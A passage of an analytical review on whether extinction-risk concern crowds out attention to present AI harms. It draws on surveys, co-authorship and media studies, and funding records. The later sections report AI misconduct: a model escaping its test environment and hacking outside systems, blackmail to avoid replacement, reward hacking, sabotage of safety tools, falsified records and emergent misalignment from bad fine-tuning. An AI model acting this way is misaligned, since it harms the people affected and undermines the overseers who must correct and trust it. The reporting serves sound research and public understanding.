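Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. Years of alarming coverage might affect people differently, by wearing them out or making the subject seem like science fiction. The experiments also added headlines without removing any. A newspaper that leads with extinction has to give another story less prominence, and readers can't worry about a harm they never hear of. Testing for that effect would require studying what editors publish.

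The same applies to institutions, where a legislator may care as much as ever about discrimination and still give the only free week on the calendar to a bill on catastrophic risks. A survey of readers' opinions can't measure that choice. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that people who discuss distant dangers don't automatically become less alert to the ones they already face.

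In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained that existential risk was drawing attention away from other AI harms. Narayanan responded to the paper by saying that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The same blog post quotes him distinguishing individual opinion from the coalitions that lobby governments, and he thought the worry had proved mistaken for both. He gave President Biden's 2023 executive order as an example of the two camps benefiting from each other while mostly refusing to work together. His change of mind isn't data, but he had no obvious reason to want this conclusion.

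Concern about present harms could also crowd out concern about extinction. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that the published finding covers only one direction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, so their design could test this direction too, but their article concentrates on the more common accusation that concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

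### Other experiments

No other team seems to have published a replication. The closest is an earlier and much smaller study, *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, which Daniel Friedrich carried out in 2023 during a course on AI governance. Friedrich surveyed students and prompted some of them to think about AI safety. Those students then expressed more support for solving problems usually classed as AI ethics. Students who worried more about one set of problems also tended to worry more about the other. A four-week project with students is weak evidence on its own, but its findings agree with most of Hoes and Gilardi's results.

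In the summer of 2026, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reported on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who used dials to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs, harm to children and loss of privacy, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation. The July version supported the part about catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

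In August the script replaced the executives with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into systems belonging to others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that the July groups had dismissed as conjecture seemed plausible to these participants. Engagious had expected that it would need to discuss present harms to gain people's trust, but not that it would also need a real example.

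There was no control group, and the August script differed in other ways, for instance by admitting that the subject sounded like Hollywood. The incident may therefore not be the only cause. More relevant here, participants in July supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

Good news about AI may weaken support for regulation more than news of another harm does. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, some of whom read about ways AI could help the environment. Those who did became more optimistic about AI's environmental effects, less favourable to regulation and more favourable to subsidies. The experiment did not involve extinction, but it suggests that a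 company hoping to avoid regulation would find it easier to promote AI's benefits than to frighten people.

### What the experts disagree about

If worry about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias, it is less clear why specialists argue about that worry. They might have different values, make different predictions, or not know each other's arguments.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) explored the last possibility. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

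The answers fell into two patterns. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Others saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43 per cent said that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible, but people who picture two camps tend to overlook that someone can hold both.

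Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

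The evidence for this is fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. Causation could also run the other way, because people who find an idea far-fetched seldom study its terminology.

Field also tried giving people the arguments. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random:

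- Stuart Russell, an author of a standard AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals.
- Bill Joy's older warning, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast of the near future, *Situational Awareness*.
- A *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction.

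Opinions moved slightly towards concern after people read a passage, but the shift could have been due to chance, and which passage they read made little difference. Only 87 respondents reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could have detected only a large effect. If these experts had merely been uninformed, reading a passage should have changed their minds. It mostly didn't, although a short excerpt teaches much less than knowing the literature would.

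Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied this question in *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, by analyzing 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's views on AI risk into a conclusion and its premises. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and filled in some that speakers had left unsaid. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

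Koçak and colleagues then paired optimists with pessimists on three subjects and used the models to find where each pair's reasoning first diverged. The table gives the percentage of these basic disagreements that fell under each heading. The small remainder concerned definitions.

| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
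| Forecasts | 25.7 | 47.8 | 10.7 |
| Current facts | 19.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Values | 11.1 | 6.7 | 33.4 |

On existential risk, two-thirds of the disagreements were about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could help us recover from the failures of a bad one. Yampolskiy expects that AI systems will modify themselves and that we will not get a second chance. On jobs, people mostly disagreed about whether new work will replace the old, as it did with earlier technologies.

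Values mattered much more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot company, offers evidence that talking to a machine can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that evidence, but he doubts that talking to a machine can replace human company. The sample for this subject was small, so the larger role of values could be due to chance, but it suggests that disputes about a present harm can be harder to settle with evidence than disputes about a future one.

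Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a method based on transcripts might miss them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recovered many unstated values. They add that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also traced the experts' disagreement to their forecasts and their views about causes.

A more important limit is that they compared optimists with pessimists about the *same* harm. Someone who puts bias first and someone who puts extinction first disagree about which harm deserves more effort. As Bristow and colleagues suggested, forecasts account for part of that disagreement. But Müller and Spielkamp object to adding up harms in a way that lets large numbers outweigh people's rights, and they could accept all of Yampolskiy's forecasts and still object. So the evidence favours forecasts and causes as the main source of disagreement about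 whether a catastrophe will happen. There is much less evidence about why people rank harms as they do.

### How the public ranks present and future harms

Existential risk does badly when pollsters make people choose between AI harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which of 18 messages on six themes would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, fifteen times. Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

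But this method makes people call one of the four messages the least compelling, even if all four terrify them. When pollsters ask about each harm separately, the gap nearly disappears. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60 per cent, in that survey and others. People seem to worry about present and future harms to a similar extent, but they find the present ones a better reason to act.

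The same survey found that people rank AI as a whole below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI harms of every kind may therefore lose more attention to other subjects than to each other.

Rankings also depend on what is on the list. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review that draws on 2023 data, reports that people around the world worry most about cybersecurity, followed by manipulation, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. Bias and inaccuracy usually rank lower, although bias was near the top in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Anyone who cites public opinion in favour of "present harms" should say which ones, because the public doesn't share all the priorities of the researchers who study those harms.

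Poll questions that don't force a choice produce very large majorities. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely American voters polled in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, including 83 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats. In the same poll, 84 per cent wanted Congress to make sure that somebody deals with the risk of losing control of AI. The institute campaigns for regulation, and an off switch is easy to support when the question mentions no cost. The poll shows that concern about losing control is widespread, but it doesn't show what voters would give up to prevent it.

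*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI. After the discussion, the 89 people who answered both questionnaires gave a median probability of 70 per cent that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The survey covered only existential risk, so it does not show whether they became less concerned about other harms.

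Specialists are hardly more united than the public. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each picked the three risks, out of 24, that they most feared would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 per cent of them, the concentration of power by 23.5 per cent and disinformation by 22.1 per cent. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5 per cent, so even the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict. The leading choices also don't all fall under either "near-term" or "long-term" harms.

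Trippenbach and colleagues are worried about extinction themselves, but based on their ranking they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They hope that voters who care about those issues will demand rules that also reduce larger risks. This is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, because it uses concern about present harms to address future ones. The July focus groups lend the strategy some support, since participants backed rules on powerful AI without fearing a catastrophe. But a law that keeps children away from chatbot companions may do nothing to restrain a runaway agent, and voters who get such a law may feel no need to ask for more.

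## Publication, attention and funding records: how separate the two research communities are

Papers, news articles and grants show what researchers, editors and foundations have done about AI harms, not just what people say about them in polls and experiments. These records can help show whether people who study present harms work separately from people who study catastrophe, and whether one group has gained at the other's expense.

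### Who writes papers with whom

In December 2025 Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". They used a language model to remove papers that contained a keyword but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed.

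Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two people from the same group, a measure known as homophily. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, judging by the sizes of the two groups.

Only 9.5 per cent of the papers were mixed, which also suggests a deep split, but there was more overlap among regular contributors. Roytburg and Miller built their network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51 per cent of them had done at least some work on both subjects. Another 27 per cent were pure safety and 22 per cent pure ethics.

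That weakens the case for two closed camps, but by less than it seems, because an author with ten safety papers counts as mixed after writing one that mentions deepfakes. If authors had picked their papers at random from the collection, at least 59 per cent would have been mixed. Authors therefore do specialise, though many do not work exclusively in one area.

The 83.1 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaboration among authors who work exclusively on one side. But co-authors both have their joint paper on their record, so someone with only pure safety papers can never have a co-author with only pure ethics papers. If the calculation had covered only such authors, homophily would have been 100 per cent. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are exactly consistent with everyone belonging to one of two groups, with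 no third group for mixed authors. Presumably mixed authors were counted on whichever side they leaned towards, so the "safety" and "ethics" groups contain many people who have done some of both.

Another problem is that the same papers both link two authors and help decide which group each belongs to. Two people who have each written three papers, two of them together, will probably end up in the same group, whatever they think of the other field. The method therefore builds in some homophily, and Roytburg and Miller's check, which shuffled the labels at random, doesn't remove it.

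Other figures in the same study suggest a milder separation. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, and 16.9 per cent of mixed pairs. If the safety and ethics labels had been assigned at random, the figure for mixed pairs would have been 21.5 per cent, so there is some distance between the groups. But ethics researchers were slightly easier to connect to safety researchers than to each other.

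Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between the two sides, but the same authors still lie on 52.9 per cent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have many co-authors, and little of it comes from the division between safety and ethics.

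### What the two communities study

In their March 2026 study of the divide, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the content of 3,550 papers. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 laboratories and research groups, such as Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

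They drew up a detailed list of risks and remedies for each field. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists together. The second pass showed where the fields overlap. The table gives some of the results.

| | Almost only in ethics papers | In both | Almost only in safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
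| Risks | No way to challenge an automated decision; management by algorithm at work; data collected without consent | Systems that nobody can explain; misleading benchmarks; weak governance; malicious use | Systems that improve themselves; AI agents that collude; written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer |
| Remedies | Designing systems together with the people they affect | Learning people's values and preferences; defending against misuse; explaining a model's outputs | Monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble |

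Ethics papers contain almost all the discussion of how the woman rejected by the hiring tool could contest the decision, while safety papers contain almost all the discussion of the runaway agent's attempts to improve itself. Anyone who wants to know what is happening inside either system would have to read both sets of papers.

Ethics and safety researchers have different purposes even when they study the same topics. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations of AI systems' behavior so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers mostly want them to prevent failures. Both fields worry that benchmarks are poor, but ethics researchers ask whether they measure fairness, and safety researchers ask whether they would reveal a dangerous ability.

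Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that papers in the two fields became more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. They measured this with software that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. They caution that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since these make prose more uniform. The shared study of chatbots may also have contributed, because researchers writing about the same technology use more of the same words, even if they ask different questions.

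The study has two larger limits. First, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assumed at the start that every paper belonged to one of two fields, and sorted papers by where they came from. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer label for work that brings social science into safety research, because its meaning was unclear, but that work probably contains much of the overlap between the two fields. Second, only one person coded the papers, using only their titles and abstracts. Shuffling the order of the papers and categories reduced some kinds of bias, but without a second coder nobody can tell how often another reader would have chosen differently.

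### How the two studies fit together

The co-authorship and topic-coding results are compatible, because two teams can study the same fault in the same model without ever working together. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the two communities are more social and institutional than intellectual.

The two studies define the communities differently. "Explainability" is on Roytburg and Miller's list of safety keywords, so if a paper at an ethics conference proposed a way to explain loan decisions and matched no other keyword, they would count it as pure safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count it as ethics. Neither study measures what researchers read. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisier sign of collaboration, but a safety researcher may learn a great deal from ethics papers without writing one.

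The evidence on topics is more useful for deciding whether to distinguish AI harms by type than the evidence on researchers' connections. Biased software and runaway agents may need different remedies whether or not the people who study them know each other. Neither study shows that merging the communities would prevent more harm.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which people handle the tension between the fields:

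- *Radical confrontation*: each side tries to discredit the other.
- *Disengagement*: people avoid the subject, often in the name of neutrality, and get on with technical work.
- *Compartmentalised coexistence*: the two sides share conferences and committees but divide up the work, so that one handles fairness and the other alignment.
- *Critical bridging*: people set out openly what they disagree about, and look for problems they can work on together.

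They recommend bridging, especially on the problems that both fields already study. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from their analysis of 3,550 papers, which didn't measure how often people behave in each of the four ways or compare the results. They also accept that confrontation may be better where a compromise would weaken regulation.

The categories are still useful for describing particular cases. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a new professional body set up to bring the fields together, and both studies praise it. But Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, the association was created for bridging, but so far it partly practises coexistence.

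### Whether attention moved in 2023

The distraction hypothesis is about change over time, which neither study of papers tested. An early attempt to test it dates from late 2023, a few months after the open letter on pausing AI and a statement on extinction had put existential risk in the news. Its author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction, looked for signs that existential risk had drawn attention away from present harms.

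Policy was one indicator of attention, and the evidence was mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order included present harms, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. At the British AI Safety Summit, however, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

Google searches were another indicator. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumed that general interest in AI was the only common cause of interest in existential risk and in the other topics,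 which is unlikely.

Prominent critics of present-day AI also gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before, and some faster. Their organisations were still raising money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. The last piece of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism, where concern about climate change doesn't seem to have stopped rich countries from cleaning up their air.

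All of this evidence is weak, as the author admitted. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so a fall in funding might not have shown up by the end of the year. The order and the grants are still evidence against the stronger complaint that talk of extinction had already pushed present harms off the agenda.

### What newspapers cover

Better data on news coverage now come from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Each article described at least one negative effect of AI, and many described several kinds.

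| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election fakes | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

A language model did the sorting, and not very accurately. On a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it put about 15 per cent of the items into plainly wrong categories. The results above cover only the six of the twelve categories in which it missed the fewest cases. The collection also leaves out articles behind paywalls. The 7.2 per cent figure is therefore rough, but errors of this size could hardly produce it if the press wrote mostly about extinction.

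A low share doesn't rule out distraction. These figures pool nearly three years of articles, so they can't show whether stories about extinction replaced stories about something else. One front-page story may also influence politicians more than fifty short reports. The period ended in October 2024, well before an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and gave journalists a concrete incident to write about.

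Counting articles by type can also hide differences in what the articles are about. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1 per cent of the articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-wing ones. These percentages don't show which side worries more about biased software, because the articles described different problems. The right-wing articles complained about Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers and about chatbots that favour the left. The left-wing ones described mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom the police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition match.

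The same thing happened with safety. Left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-wing outlets wrote about the end of humanity. Articles on both subjects went into a single category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which made up 20.0 per cent of the American articles. A researcher who used that category to measure attention to catastrophe would greatly overestimate it.

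The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks their shares of coverage over time. It finds that some themes' shares have grown, others have shrunk, and some themes come and go. A theme's share can fall even while the number of articles about it rises.

### Where the money goes

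Critics of existential risk mention money more often than any other resource, and the records for it are the most lopsided. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main private funders of AI safety, with figures up to 1 November 2026. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants that appears on its own list, calls many of the numbers best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
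|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Eight smaller funders | $67 million | $202 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because funders give to each other's programmes. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may go to risks other than AI. But its public database omits some very large grants, including one of $160 million. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate, and the foundation had not yet published a list of the grants behind it. Even so, private money for AI safety has clearly grown very fast, and most of the 2025 total came from one organisation.

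The largest pledge for work on present harms in these records is Humanity AI. Ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and MacArthur, promised it $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the first grants from the shared fund came in May 2026. They included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which works on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which supports research led by the communities that AI affects. Humanity AI set aside another $10 million for an open call.

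The eighteenfold gap between the $1.85 billion on Manifund's list and Humanity AI's $100 million is not a sound measure of how much more funding safety gets. Humanity AI is a single initiative, and Ford and MacArthur were funding work on present harms years before it existed. It also supports things that have little to do with preventing harm, such as the arts. Not all the money on Manifund's list goes to work on extinction. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people, and a new German fund covers the concentration of power, which Gebru and colleagues counted among the harms happening now.

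Any total by type of harm depends on how someone classifies cases like these. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Manifund lists as giving $35 million in 2025. It assigns each of the 89 organisations the fund recommended to one or two causes, based on their websites, and finds that about 86 per cent of the money went to AI. Its main categories do not divide AI any further. Working out how much went to preventing bias and how much to preventing a takeover would mean sorting the same organisations again, and many of them work on problems common to both.

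Funding for AI safety and funding for work on present harms have both grown, which suggests that the first has not largely displaced the second. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, and two years later Humanity AI promised $500 million. The donors are also largely different. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, though Moskovitz now contributes too. If these safety donors had never heard of existential risk, they might well have given to global health rather than to the study of hiring software. A smaller effect is still possible, because Ford or Mellon might have given even more to work on present harms if extinction had never made the news.

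The records cover governments and companies much less fully. Manifund mentions some public programmes, such as a fund of over £27 million for alignment research at Britain's AI Security Institute, to which companies and charities also contribute. But it doesn't set out to cover public budgets, and a list of safety funders would miss what an equality regulator spends on investigating biased software. Neither Manifund's list nor the Humanity AI announcements cover what AI companies spend on their own staff. These sources therefore can't provide a reliable total for spending on present harms, or show whether companies have moved people from ethics to safety. For example, when Google moved most of an ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, a count of grants would have shown no change.

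## Incidents and technical studies: whether different harms share causes and remedies

The distance between the two research communities matters more if the harms they study have common causes. If biased software and runaway agents go wrong for the same reasons, work on one may partly solve the other, and a funder should count both benefits. The two teams lose little by ignoring each other if the harms have little in common. The merits-only view could rank efforts in either case, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice to merge teams and share conferences depends largely on the harms being continuous.

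*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, lists reasons for people concerned with the near term and people concerned with the long term to read each other's work. Those concerned with the long term should care about the research directions, policies and collaborations that others are developing now, because these could affect how advanced AI turns out. Those concerned with the near term could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

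Most of these links could exist even if the harms had no technical cause in common. For example, a government that sets up an agency to inspect hiring software will already have trained inspectors and the legal power to demand records when a more serious harm appears. Only the link through research directions requires that a method for addressing one harm also work on another.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* gives hate speech and bomb-making instructions as an example of different harms with the same source, a model's training text. They also describe some catastrophes as "scaled up" versions of social harms. For example, AI might undermine democracy so badly that people permanently lose their political power.

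The example of hate speech and bombs is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly everything a language model does, harmful or not, comes from its training text. A common source also doesn't guarantee a common remedy. If a developer deletes racist forum posts from the training data, the chemistry textbooks remain, and the developer may not want to delete those.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that expecting methods that work on today's systems to work on more advanced ones requires an extra assumption, which is more plausible in some cases than in others. A way of supervising models that only write text may fail on other kinds of model, and findings about the internal workings of one design may not apply to the next. Evidence that two harms have the same cause in a current model therefore doesn't establish whether a remedy will work on later models.

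### Bad training that spreads

Evidence that different harms can share a cause appeared in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several well-behaved language models, giving them further training on a narrow set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the request explained that the insecure code was for teaching. So the flaws alone weren't enough to cause it, and the models may have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

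The usual test for emergent misalignment consists of eight open-ended prompts, including one about gender roles and one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A single fault in training can therefore bring out both the contempt for women that worries people who study bias and the desire for power that worries those who study takeover. But the prompts don't test whether a model that makes sexist remarks would also rank job applicants differently by gender.

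The effect appears in more than one model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the same test on two OpenAI models and two from the Chinese Qwen family. Each version of a model gave 30 answers to each prompt, 240 in total, and another AI model scored them. All four models scored worse after training on insecure code.

The effect also occurs outside code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They paired the questions with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This is a good argument for ordinary quality control, because a company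 that checks its training data for bad advice about brakes protects drivers and may also prevent misaligned behaviour that has nothing to do with cars.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, before and after the narrow training. The shifts in activations on the training prompts and on the unrelated test prompts had moderate to high overlap, as one would expect if the training had altered something general. But the resulting misalignment was "broad (yet uneven)". Some questions brought it out more than others, and the activations from before the narrow training gave some indication of which ones would.

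In all these experiments, researchers deliberately made a model worse, and no company would choose to train its chatbot on thousands of pieces of bad advice. A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 comes closer to ordinary practice, because it used real coding environments from the development of Claude, its AI model. It examined reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, for instance by passing the tests without solving the problem. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to. The study therefore links a behaviour that can cause minor harm, such as leaving a customer with a program that doesn't work, to sabotage of the tools meant to control a model, which is close to what people fear from an AI takeover.

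### Whether a repair spreads too

These studies show that a narrow fault in training can spread. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice depends on a different claim, that a narrow repair also spreads, so that work on a small harm helps with a large one.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers a rare direct measurement. Researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned. They then tried to repair it by steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They used a direction associated with honesty, found in the original model, and tried two versions of the method.

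| | Original model | After the financial advice | Steered, version 1 | Steered, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Score on an honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it had been before the bad training. It also reduced the other misbehaviour, but by just under half at best.

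Such a figure can change how projects rank. Suppose a project would prevent 40 units of harm from bad financial advice, and another 100 units from more dangerous behaviour if its method worked equally well there. If half the effect carries over, the project is worth 90 units. If none does, it is worth 40, and a rival project worth 60 should get the money. A funder who accepts the merits-only view therefore needs to estimate how well each method transfers. Llama's half is one result for one model, which is too little to generalize from.

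Other repairs can look more complete than they are. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A DeepSeek model trained this way seemed well behaved on the standard test, whatever the share of insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to work as a programmer, the misaligned answers returned, and a larger share of insecure code produced more of them. Two OpenAI models showed the same pattern.

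### Remedies that do not carry over

Some remedies suit only one kind of harm. In participatory design, the people a system will affect help decide how it works. This makes sense for the hiring tool, because people disagree about what a fair ranking would be, and a woman returning to work after years of looking after children knows things about fairness in hiring that a programmer may not. It would do much less about an agent that breaks into a government computer, because nearly everyone already agrees that the agent shouldn't do that, and the difficulty is stopping it.

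Conversely, cutting an agent off from the internet during tests protects outsiders but does nothing for job applicants. These arguments rest on how the remedies work. An experiment might still show some benefit, for instance if website owners could tell developers which agent actions would do them the most damage.

Whether remedies carry over to more capable systems is harder to study, since those systems don't exist yet. Sandwiching is a partial solution for researchers who want to supervise AI that knows more than they do. They choose a task at which a model is better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. The ordinary person tries to supervise the model, and the expert then checks how well that went. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that researchers hope a method that passes this test will also work where no expert exists. It may, but the experiment can't confirm this because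 it always needs an expert to do the checking.

Some failures can't appear until AI systems gain new abilities. A chatbot that only answers questions can't falsify a company's files. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies of AI agents that altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. Researchers could have imagined such failures in 2020, but they would have had no system to test a remedy on.

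Anthropic's experience with blackmail shows both shared causes and the limits of a remedy. In 2025 it tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company that planned to replace the model. The model attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of the test scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post, and in one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, which fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about training text. But chat-based safety training had worked less well once the models could use tools. Anthropic improved the training, and its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards got a perfect score on the test, but in July 2026 Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia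 police a false tip about a murder.

### Small harms with a "long-term" cause

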